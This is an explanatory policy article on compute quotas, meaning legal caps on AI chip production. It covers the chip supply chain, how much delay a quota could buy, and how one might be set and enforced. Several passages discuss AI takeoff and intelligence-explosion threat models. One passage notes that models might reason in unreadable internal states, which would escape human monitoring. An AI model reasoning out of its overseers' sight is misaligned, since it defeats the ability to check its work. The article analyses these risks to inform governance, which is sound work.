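# Compute quotas: limits on AI chip production and their effects on prices, profits and factory investment

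## What a compute quota is and what it would limit

A compute quota is a legal limit on how much AI computing hardware manufacturers may produce in a year. "Compute" means computing power, the capacity to do the vast amount of arithmetic needed to train AI systems and run them for users. Most of that capacity comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A quota could cap the number of these chips or their total computing power. Its purpose would be to slow the growth of compute so that AI safety research has time to catch up.

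The term "compute quota" comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a policy paper by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. No government has adopted a production quota for AI chips.

A compute quota limits how many AI chips are made, which neither limits on training runs nor export controls do directly. Limits on training runs restrict how much compute a developer may use to train a single model. Export controls, such as the American rules on AI chips for China, restrict where chips may go.

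### From design to data centre

A limit on output is conceivable because so few companies can make AI chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a supply chain with several steps that only one to three firms can carry out. The production of an Nvidia GPU illustrates this.

Nvidia's engineers first design the chip, producing a set of files that describe its physical layout. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. Like most chip designers, Nvidia then sends the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

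TSMC builds circuits in its chip factories, or fabs, on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon typically 300 mm across. The finest features require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those that Google, Amazon and AMD design, and most of its facilities are in Taiwan.

The processor also needs very fast memory close beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of the chip, and ship it to TSMC for packaging. TSMC sets the processor and the stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Conventional packaging cannot connect the two densely enough, so Epoch AI regards CoWoS capacity as a critical chokepoint.

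The finished GPU then goes into a data centre, where it draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

A regulator could target AI chips more precisely at some of these steps than at others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers supplied by TSMC (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic (processors made on the most modern production lines), and the rest went into smartphones and other products. A cap on advanced wafers would therefore affect many products unrelated to AI, while a cap on packaging would fall almost entirely on AI chips.

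Huawei is the main exception. American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its Ascend chips are now made through a separate manufacturing chain. They made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. A quota that applied only to TSMC and its suppliers would not cover them.

The supply chain also has a physical limit, because it can grow only as fast as its slowest stage. That stage was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and probably memory by late 2025. A quota changes output only if regulators set it below what the chain would have produced anyway. Economists call such a quota binding. Even in the chip shortage of 2025–26, when AI companies wanted more chips than they could get, a quota above the industry's actual capacity would not have changed output.

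### Annual output and installed stock

A quota limits annual output, which is the compute that manufacturers add in a year. It affects installed stock, which is all the compute in service at a given moment, only gradually, as each year's smaller addition joins the chips already running.

The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip's computing power as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

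The number of chips produced can grow more slowly than their combined computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted towards more powerful models, according to the list of findings on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that trend held, a quota that froze the number of chips made each year would still let the compute in each year's output grow by about 60% annually.

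The H100-equivalent is a rough measure because it is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can fall short of them. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for running AI agents. Epoch AI has built a second index that includes them. On that index, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations alone grew 2.6 times.

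*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6 times a year, in a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was led by Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher figure of 3.3 times a year, but it measures growth in the total stock rather than quarterly sales, and its data start in 2022 and so include the 2023 surge.

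Chip designers had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation by then, assuming that a chip starts work one quarter after its sale. These figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and for most individual chip types the plausible range spans a factor of about two. Extrapolating the past growth rate of 2.5 times a year puts total sales near 50 million by the end of 2026.

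Because output has grown so fast, most of the stock is new. When output grows 2.5 times every year, the latest year accounts for 60% of all chips ever made, or about 12 million of the 20 million. If a quota had then frozen output at 12 million a year, the total would still have more than doubled in two years, to 44 million, compared with 125 million without a quota. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because new chips far outnumber old ones. Under a constant quota, though, retirements would offset a growing share of each year's additions, and the stock would eventually level off.

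### The proposal and its drawbacks

The idea of slowing computing by regulating chip factories, or fabs, is older than the term "compute quota". Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* examined whether states could deliberately hold back Moore's law, the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The essay was concerned with whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, which many people consider potentially dangerous. Emulation would need enormous amounts of cheap computing power, which depends on advanced fabs. Because these fabs are few, expensive and easy for governments to control, regulating them globally could delay emulation.

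As evidence for the bottleneck, Gwern noted that about twenty manufacturers could make chips of the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make the much finer 22- and 20-nanometre ones. Gwern also cited the price of a new fab, which rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. Gwern argued that even if pressure on the big fabs pushed production into many small ones, the shift itself would slow progress, because economies of scale in chipmaking are so large that small fabs would make more expensive chips.

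Gwern acknowledges that regulation of this kind would probably keep the price of processing power up, which would make cheap devices harder to produce and hurt poorer countries, and that slower economic growth leads to deaths. Gwern tries to show only that a slowdown is feasible, not that it would be worth these harms.

Sastry and colleagues would apply most controls on compute much more narrowly, to high-end data-centre chips. They would exempt ordinary processors, partly because their supply chain is far less concentrated and partly because controlling them would intrude too far on privacy and economic life.

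Their case for limiting compute starts from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, so a government would struggle to ration them. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Few companies manufacture them. For these reasons, compute is perhaps the easiest input to adjust in a way that others can verify.

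The paper reports three reasons to want a slowdown: leading developers may be unable to protect dangerous systems from theft, AI may advance faster than the measures meant to keep it safe, and society may not be ready to absorb it. It also describes the opportunity costs of slowing down as extremely high. The quota is one of several illustrative ideas in the paper, and the co-authors disagreed considerably about which, if any, would be desirable.

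The proposal, which takes up only a few lines, is for a regulation that would limit how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues expect it to set a theoretical upper bound on the compute available for AI at any given time and to slow growth in the amount in use, which they say might let safety work catch up. They are right to be cautious, because a quota limits only one input, and better algorithms can still get more capability from the same chips.

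They present this as an option even when many countries cannot agree on common rules, which makes sense if a few countries host the supply chain's bottlenecks. But they warn that a slowdown by one company or group of countries may achieve little if rivals carry on, and they doubt that rules binding on rival blocs are feasible. Huawei's separate supply chain is the clearest example of this problem, although its share of output is still small.

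Most of the paper's discussion of the quota is about its drawbacks. A quota would probably raise the price of compute, which would do the most harm to those who already struggle to afford any. Elsewhere, the paper notes how little compute universities and start-ups have compared with the AI industry, so these are the groups a quota would probably hurt most.

A quota could also cut chipmakers' profits, depending on how tight it was, which would give powerful firms a lasting reason to fight it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that producers sometimes gain from limits on output, but think this is unlikely here because chipmakers already have a good deal of power over their prices.

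They also expect less investment in chip factories. That would conflict with the policy of the many governments that now subsidise them, and it would make the quota hard to reverse. A new factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build. If companies had stopped building them and the existing ones were already at full capacity, lifting the quota might bring no extra chips for several years. A quota meant to be temporary could therefore cause a much longer slowdown than the government intended.

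Their remaining objection is that a quota doesn't let the government choose who receives the chips, although higher prices would drive some buyers out. This may be a more serious problem than the paper's brief treatment suggests. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the estimated 16 million in operation. Under a binding quota, such developers could keep expanding for some time by outbidding everyone else, leaving other users short of chips while the most advanced systems continued to grow. Sastry and colleagues also describe an alternative, a compute reserve, which would let officials choose the recipients because a public body would buy the chips and control their release.

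## How much time a quota could buy

A short equation links a quota to the compute that AI developers have at their disposal. Next year's stock equals the chips that survive from this year plus the year's output:

S(next year) = (1 − d) × S(this year) + Q

Here S is the installed stock, d is the share of it that owners retire each year, and Q is annual output. A quota limits only Q. Sastry and colleagues similarly expect their compute reserve to slow AI progress without rolling it back, because total compute would keep rising and developers would keep the chips they already had.

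Suppose AI chip output has been growing 2.5 times a year, owners never retire chips, and this year's output is 100 units. Based on 2025 output, each unit would represent about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Output was 40 last year and 16 the year before, and adding up all years gives a stock of 167. Regulators now freeze output at 100 a year.

| Years after the freeze | Stock under the quota | Growth over the year | Stock without a quota |
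|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | – | 167 |
| 1 | 267 | 60% | 417 |
| 2 | 367 | 38% | 1,042 |
| 3 | 467 | 27% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 567 | 21% | 6,510 |

After four years, the stock is 3.4 times its starting size, compared with 39 times without the quota. The quota's effect is weak at first, because annual output frozen at 100 is still large relative to a stock of 167, but it grows each year the quota lasts. If every chip lasted five years, retirements would hold the stock at 500 from the fourth year on.

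### From compute to capability

How much a quota would delay AI progress depends on how closely AI capability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) addresses this question most explicitly. It measures capability using the research organisation METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

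Their derivation starts from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon, Y, depends on the compute used to train a model, C, multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

If better methods let developers get the same result from half the compute, A has doubled. The second assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

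rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up the search for better methods, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

The first equation implies that

growth of Y = e × (growth of C + growth of A)

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one per cent and the algorithms stay the same. (Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, so half of a 2.5-fold annual growth rate is about 1.6-fold.)

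Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow in proportion to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, that ratio settles at a constant value. When A lags behind, the ratio rises and progress quickens until A has caught up; when A runs ahead, the opposite happens. Once the ratio is constant,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's total research compute, R, then C and E both grow as fast as R does. Substituting gives the main result:

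growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The last step relies on Y and R having both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which means e must have been roughly constant. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper's values are about 0.45 for e and 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon nearly doubles each time compute doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. If e is constant, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, at the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained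 after allowing for each model family and benchmark. The figure rose to 94.9% when they corrected for models that didn't have the most efficient balance of model size and training data.

The paper doesn't present this test as decisive. It covers only two model families, infers Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks, and measures Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens somewhat at the top. More importantly, the test bears only on the first equation. It provides no evidence that algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute does, which is the assumption that matters most for a quota.

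Their forecasts use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 under a simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and the delay for week-long tasks increases from two years to seven.

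In the example, compute grows 3.4-fold over four years under the quota. At the old pace of 2.5 times a year, that growth would take about 1.3 years (ln 3.4 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.34). If AI developers' research compute grows in step with the world's stock, four years under the quota yield about 1.3 years of progress at the old pace, a delay of about 2.7 years. About half a year of that progress comes in the first year and only a fifth of a year in the fourth. The time horizon would lengthen roughly fivefold over the four years, compared with more than a hundredfold on the old trend.

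The length of the delay depends heavily on the unit in which regulators set the limit. If they froze the number of chips and computing power per chip kept rising by 60% a year, the stock of computing power would grow almost tenfold in four years. That growth is equivalent to 2.5 years of progress, so the quota would delay progress by only 1.5 years.

### How far algorithms depend on compute

The estimate of 1.3 years assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by noting that algorithms settle at their new growth rate within months. But they settle that quickly because compute has been growing so fast, and they would adjust much more slowly under a freeze. Solving the second equation for the example, with β set at 1 and λ at 0.95, gives about 1.9 years of progress over the four years. Values of β from 0.5 to 2 give results from 2.1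 years down to 1.7.

Algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments, and a chip quota doesn't limit hiring. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model both, giving researchers about two thirds of the weight and using the growth rate of OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is larger under a quota as severe as the one in the example, which cuts compute growth by much more than half. If staff numbers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the four years would again yield about 1.9 years of progress.

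Evidence from individual discoveries is less favourable to a quota. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had.

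Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, ran on one machine with eight GPUs, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many GPUs, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

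Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a compute cap. A cap of eight H100s, or of the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Any production quota under discussion would also be far looser than the caps Barnett tested, leaving the large developers with hundreds of thousands of chips each.

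The study may understate how much compute matters. It counts published experiments but not failed ones, and it mostly omits the later work of checking that a method still helps in a very large model. It also excludes innovations that closed labs kept secret and everything done after pretraining. Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since some contribute far more than others. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take around 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might have some effect. However, scarcity would push researchers to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so they may need less compute than they used in the past.

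How long a quota could slow AI progress depends a good deal on whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a central point of dispute about how fast AI could improve through software alone. A quota slows researchers if they can find the most important advances only with large experiments, but has little effect on their pace if small models are enough.

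An estimate from an online discussion of export controls falls between the two positions. It assumes that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so five times less compute makes algorithmic progress about two times slower. This is a judgement about the current margin, not a measurement. Barnett's figure for past algorithmic progress is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Combined with that figure, the estimate also gives about 1.9 years of progress in the example. In the extreme case, where algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute, the result is 2.8 years.

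| Algorithmic progress during the four years | Progress at the old pace | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| Slows at once, in proportion to compute growth | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Slows gradually (β = 1) | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Slows at once, but research staff keep growing | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Varies with the square root of compute | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Does not slow at all | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |

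About two years seems the most reasonable central estimate for this example, though the three calculations behind it share many assumptions and agree partly by chance.

### If AI speeds up its own development

None of these calculations accounts for AI research that accelerates itself. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Their main model assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or artificial, does not speed it up. They say the model holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

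That restriction looks more serious in 2026 than it did when they wrote. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts from the fact that AI models can now do AI research, much of which is software engineering, so each improvement speeds up work on the next model. The paper uses "takeoff" for the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It takes the starting point from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy scenarios and calls the first such AI the Automated Coder.

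A software intelligence explosion would occur if AI could keep improving its own algorithms at an accelerating rate on existing chips. One objection is that this would require experiments, and the compute for them would run short. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively argues that this objection is unconvincing.

A quota could still matter in that case, because automated researchers run on chips too. With less compute, fewer of them can work and they can run fewer experiments. The estimated slowdown from the export-control discussion is therefore larger once AI does all the research, when having one-fifth of the compute makes progress about 3.5 times slower. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project, that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence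 explosion about five times faster.

By the fourth year of the example, the stock is about 11 times smaller than it would have been without the quota. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, a takeoff that began then would run five or six times more slowly, so one that would have taken a year might take more than five. The quota would help much less if it began at the same time as a takeoff lasting 18 months. The stock would still almost double during that time, ending at about half the size it would have reached without the quota, and progress would slow by a factor of less than two. A government that wanted a quota to slow a takeoff substantially would therefore have to adopt it years in advance, before anyone could be sure when takeoff would come.

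One participant in the online debate about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, expected far more from restricting compute. The participant proposed a variant called "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic progress continue at the slower pace that results. The participant thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation.

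The simple model can produce a number of that size. Suppose dangerous capabilities are three years away at the old pace. A freeze on output stretches those three years to about 24 if algorithms slow at once (first row of the table), but to less than ten if they adjust gradually (second row). A small change in this untested assumption about algorithms therefore changes the result by more than a decade, and a software intelligence explosion could shorten either figure. Fifteen to thirty years is possible but at the optimistic end, and it would probably take something stricter than a freeze at the current level of output.

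### The leading labs' share of compute

The calculations also assume that the compute of the most advanced developers rises and falls with the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. With xAI and the frontier labs within Google and Meta included, the share is still less than half. The rest goes to things like recommendation systems, smaller language-model companies and models for images, biology or robotics.

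OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two leaders start with 20% of all AI compute and that their share grows by a third every year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

Under a quota, the leaders could still increase their share of compute by outbidding other buyers. In the example, going from 20% to 60% in four years would raise their compute about tenfold instead of 3.4-fold. If algorithmic progress slowed as soon as compute growth did, the leaders would make 2.5 years of progress at the old pace in those four years, so the quota would delay them by 1.5 years instead of 2.7. If algorithmic progress didn't slow at all, the delay would be only about eight months. These figures probably understate the delay, because the leaders would have gained some of that share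 without a quota.

Developers can also reassign chips they already have. The time horizon depends on research compute, but labs use a large part of their chips to serve customers. A lab that could buy no more chips could shift some of these to research, although it would lose revenue and therefore some of its ability to outbid others.

Both reserves run out once the leaders hold most of the world's compute and have shifted what they can to research. Their compute can then grow only as fast as the world's total, so the quota affects them fully.

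Growth without a quota is also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects it to become harder to sustain. Once the leading labs can no longer gain share, fourfold annual growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If the world's stock would only have doubled each year without a quota, it would have taken 1.8 years to reach the level that the quota allows in four, so the quota would buy 2.2 years instead of 2.7.

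### Whether the time would help safety

A delay is useful only if people do something with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes quotas on chip production, predicts that they would give regulators time to introduce safety evaluations before compute growth outpaces them. Writing standards, training inspectors and passing laws take months or years however many chips there are, so almost any delay helps with this work.

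Technical safety research, by contrast, needs compute. It includes testing models, studying what happens inside them and finding ways to make them pursue the goals their developers intend. The experiments often have to run on large, recent models, and a quota makes chips scarcer for this research too.

Suppose that safety research receives a fixed share of all compute. Over the four years of the example, the frozen stock gives it about a fifth as much computing as the growing stock would. But the amount of safety work done before AI reaches a given level of capability matters more than the amount done by a given date. If algorithmic progress slows with compute, developers without a quota need only 1.3 years to reach the level that developers under the quota reach in four, so the quota more than triples the computing that goes into safety before that point. If algorithmic progress doesn't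 slow at all, developers without a quota need 2.8 years and have a much larger stock for most of that time, so the quota leaves safety research with about a third less computing. Both the length of the delay and whether safety research gains any computing from it therefore depend on how much algorithmic progress slows.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took only about 6% of its research compute. The figure comes from best-effort labels for a single week, and the paper notes that labs don't yet keep accounts good enough for an audit. It also describes an agreement among six companies, including chip firms, to track their models' capabilities and alignment, but the agreement reserves no compute for safety research. In the paper's economic model, a regulator concerned about catastrophe would usually take compute for extra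 safety work from capability research rather than ration customers further. A production quota reduces the total supply of compute but leaves each company to decide what to cut, unless separate rules govern how labs use their compute.

People also disagree about when extra time is worth having. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would hold the compute for AI research to a constant percentage of a lab's total. It argues that most of the time gained under such a rule would come while AI is still relatively weak. It favors gaining time late in takeoff, when a month could be worth far more than it is now, because moving too fast is most dangerous then and more capable AIs could help with alignment and governance.

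This objection applies to a quota, though in a different way. The effect of a freeze on output is weakest in the first year and then grows, so a quota that began a few years before takeoff would be strongest when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable. But nobody knows when that will be, and a quota acts too slowly for regulators to tighten it at the last moment. They could start so early that progress slows for years before capable AIs are available to help, or so late that the chips are already in data centres.

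A 2026 essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, reaches a similar conclusion about pauses. It argues that preparation has the most effect during critical windows, which nobody can predict precisely. Pausing before a window opens stops progress when safety work achieves little, and delays the evidence about when the window will come. The essay argues for a brake that governments can adjust as they learn more.

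*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the AI 2040 scenario, goes further, arguing that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to its value. Findings about one kind of AI may not apply to the next. Researchers would later have discarded most of the safety work done during a long pause before the transformer was invented, for example. On this view, a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than a ten-year one at a low level of capability. A slowdown that comes too early or is badly run could do net harm by using up political support or a lead over rivals.

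The same essay raises a problem specific to compute. Some safer ways of building AI are less efficient. For example, people can monitor models that reason in written words, but models might use less compute if they reasoned in internal numerical states that people can't read. Developers can accept this inefficiency, or "safety tax", if they have compute to spare. A quota leaves them with less, which increases the pressure to adopt the more efficient but less transparent design.

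Its author estimates the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50% with a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps that don't exempt safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The second case is the closest to a compute quota. These are one person's estimates, and that person helped write Plan A. Even so, the author, who is critical of crude compute limits, thinks they would more than double the chance of a great future compared with no slowdown. That estimate assumes the slowdown lasts ten years, and a quota might well produce a shorter one.

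### What happens if restraint collapses

Any slowdown may end earlier than planned, and the stock of chips then determines how quickly AI can advance. A quota keeps that stock smaller, which is its strongest advantage over some more elaborate plans. Plan A, for example, combines a pause on software progress, under a US-China agreement, with a very large expansion of compute. Capability then grows mainly through hardware, which inspectors can watch, and less through algorithms, which can leak to secret projects. The extra chips also offset the safety tax.

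Forethought calls this accumulated compute "dry tinder". Under Plan A the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that followed a breakdown of the agreement in 2033 would be 25 times faster than one at the start of the agreement. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, enough to compress a year of progress into less than a day. This prospect also makes the agreement less stable, because a government that fears a rival's secret project has a reason to move first.

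Plan A's answer is to place each side's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation and act within days, or that they would choose to destroy so much of their own economy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that one of its co-authors, who supports the plan, gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

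A quota leaves much less compute available for an intelligence explosion. In the example, the stock of compute grows 3.4-fold in four years under the quota. If the quota then collapsed, the world would begin the race with about an eleventh of the compute it would have had without one. Because the stock would still have grown, an intelligence explosion would run a little over twice as fast as one at the start of the quota.

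Forethought's preferred alternative to Plan A resembles a strict quota. Governments would ban new chips and factories, and developers would raise capability slowly through better software. Forethought admits two large drawbacks. Software progress tends to favour smaller models whose reasoning is harder to read, and it spreads more easily to covert projects. Forethought is unsure which route is safer overall, but leans towards limiting hardware first because that choice is easier to reverse. A government can allow more chips later, though they will take time to arrive. Persuading anyone to destroy existing data centres would be very hard.

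## How a quota would be set, shared out and policed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* contains the fullest written design for limiting chip production. Governments would agree on which chips count as high-performance, and countries or blocs would divide production quotas among their own manufacturers. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set amount, and inspectors would check factory records against output. The design is about a page long and gives no figure for the cap, no schedule for changing it in later years and no rule for dividing it among countries or firms.

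### Chips, computing power, wafers or memory

The Pause Button design would limit the number of high-performance chips, which are easy to count but keep getting faster. Shipments of Google's TPUs rose 65% in the third quarter of 2026 while their total computing power doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), puts that quarter's shipments at roughly 800,000 chips. If a quota had held Broadcom to the previous quarter's number, about 485,000, the computing power it shipped would still have risen by 21%. Broadcom had also begun production shipments of another model, the TPU 8i, whose performance its chief executive called at least comparable to that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

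A limit on the number of chips would also change how companies design them. Nvidia's B200 already joins two large processors in one package. If regulators counted packages, designers would have a reason to join four or more, and computing power per package would rise faster than it does now.

Counting computing power removes that incentive, because a chip that is twice as fast uses up twice as much of the quota. But the H100-equivalent leaves out memory, so one H100-equivalent of AMD's MI300X may be more or less useful than one of Google's TPUv6, depending on the job. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

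Designers would probably exploit that gap, as they have before. When American export rules limited processing speed, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It had about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed but faster memory, which made it poor for training but good for running finished models. A quota based on the same measure would push the whole industry towards chips like the H20. Designers could also add speed in number formats the rule left out, such as 4-bit.

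Regulators could instead count the inputs at a handful of factories. If they counted advanced wafers, they would need to know what each one was for in order to exempt phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory is a better target because nearly all of it goes into AI chips. But designers could get more computing out of each gigabyte or avoid this kind of memory altogether, as the American chip company Cerebras already does by keeping the memory on the processor itself.

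Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of component use show that even outsiders can do this sort of accounting. Regulators with access to company records could do much better. The most robust approach would probably be to set the cap in terms of computing power, with memory included in the formula, and to check companies' declarations against counts of wafers and memory stacks.

### The level and its path

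Regulators would then have to set the quota's level and decide how it changes each year. The example from the previous section, with annual output of 100 units and a stock of 167, illustrates the effects of these choices. The table assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. If it slows later, every delay is shorter.

| Output allowed over four years | Stock at the end | Time bought |
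|---|---|---|
| Half the current level | 367 | 3.1 years |
| Frozen at the current level | 567 | 2.7 years |
| 30% more each year | 971 | 2.1 years |
| Twice as much each year | 3,167 | 0.8 years |

Halving output causes only about six months more delay than freezing it, because most of the delay comes from stopping growth. A government worried about the economic cost could therefore choose a freeze over a deep cut and lose little of the delay. It could also allow modest growth and keep most of the delay, but an allowance that doubled every year would eliminate most of it.

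The AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A, is far more permissive. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe tradable compute permits that hold growth to one doubling a year. The scenario has a looser cap for the early 2030s, which lets the production of robots and compute quadruple each year. The American limit for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times all the AI compute that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A cap that allowed fourfold growth would have no effect today, when output grows 2.5-fold a year. It limits production in the scenario because AI and robots have made much faster growth possible.

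The Pause Button design would let governments adjust quotas in response to risk assessments, demand, geopolitical stability and stockpiles of hardware. Including demand is odd, since a quota that kept rising to meet it would never limit production. A schedule fixed years ahead would let companies plan and make it harder for them to lobby against the quota each year, but regulators could not adjust it after surprises. A reasonable compromise would be a published schedule that regulators could change only on narrow grounds, such as new evidence of danger.

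Better algorithms are a separate problem because they make each permitted chip more useful. For limits on training runs, the same paper suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. Regulators could similarly lower a production quota as algorithms improve, but this approach has a limit. At Barnett's threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress, existing chips would become three times as useful every year even if factories made no new ones.

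### Who receives the allowances

Free allocation to existing producers is the easiest option politically. Each firm would receive production allowances in proportion to its past output and keep the quota rent, the gap between a chip's price under the quota and its cost. The choice of reference period matters a lot because the industry is growing so fast. If regulators based allowances on the second quarter of 2026, Google's TPU programme would receive half of what it produced in the third. If they announced that next year's output would count, every producer would have a reason to make as many chips as possible that year.

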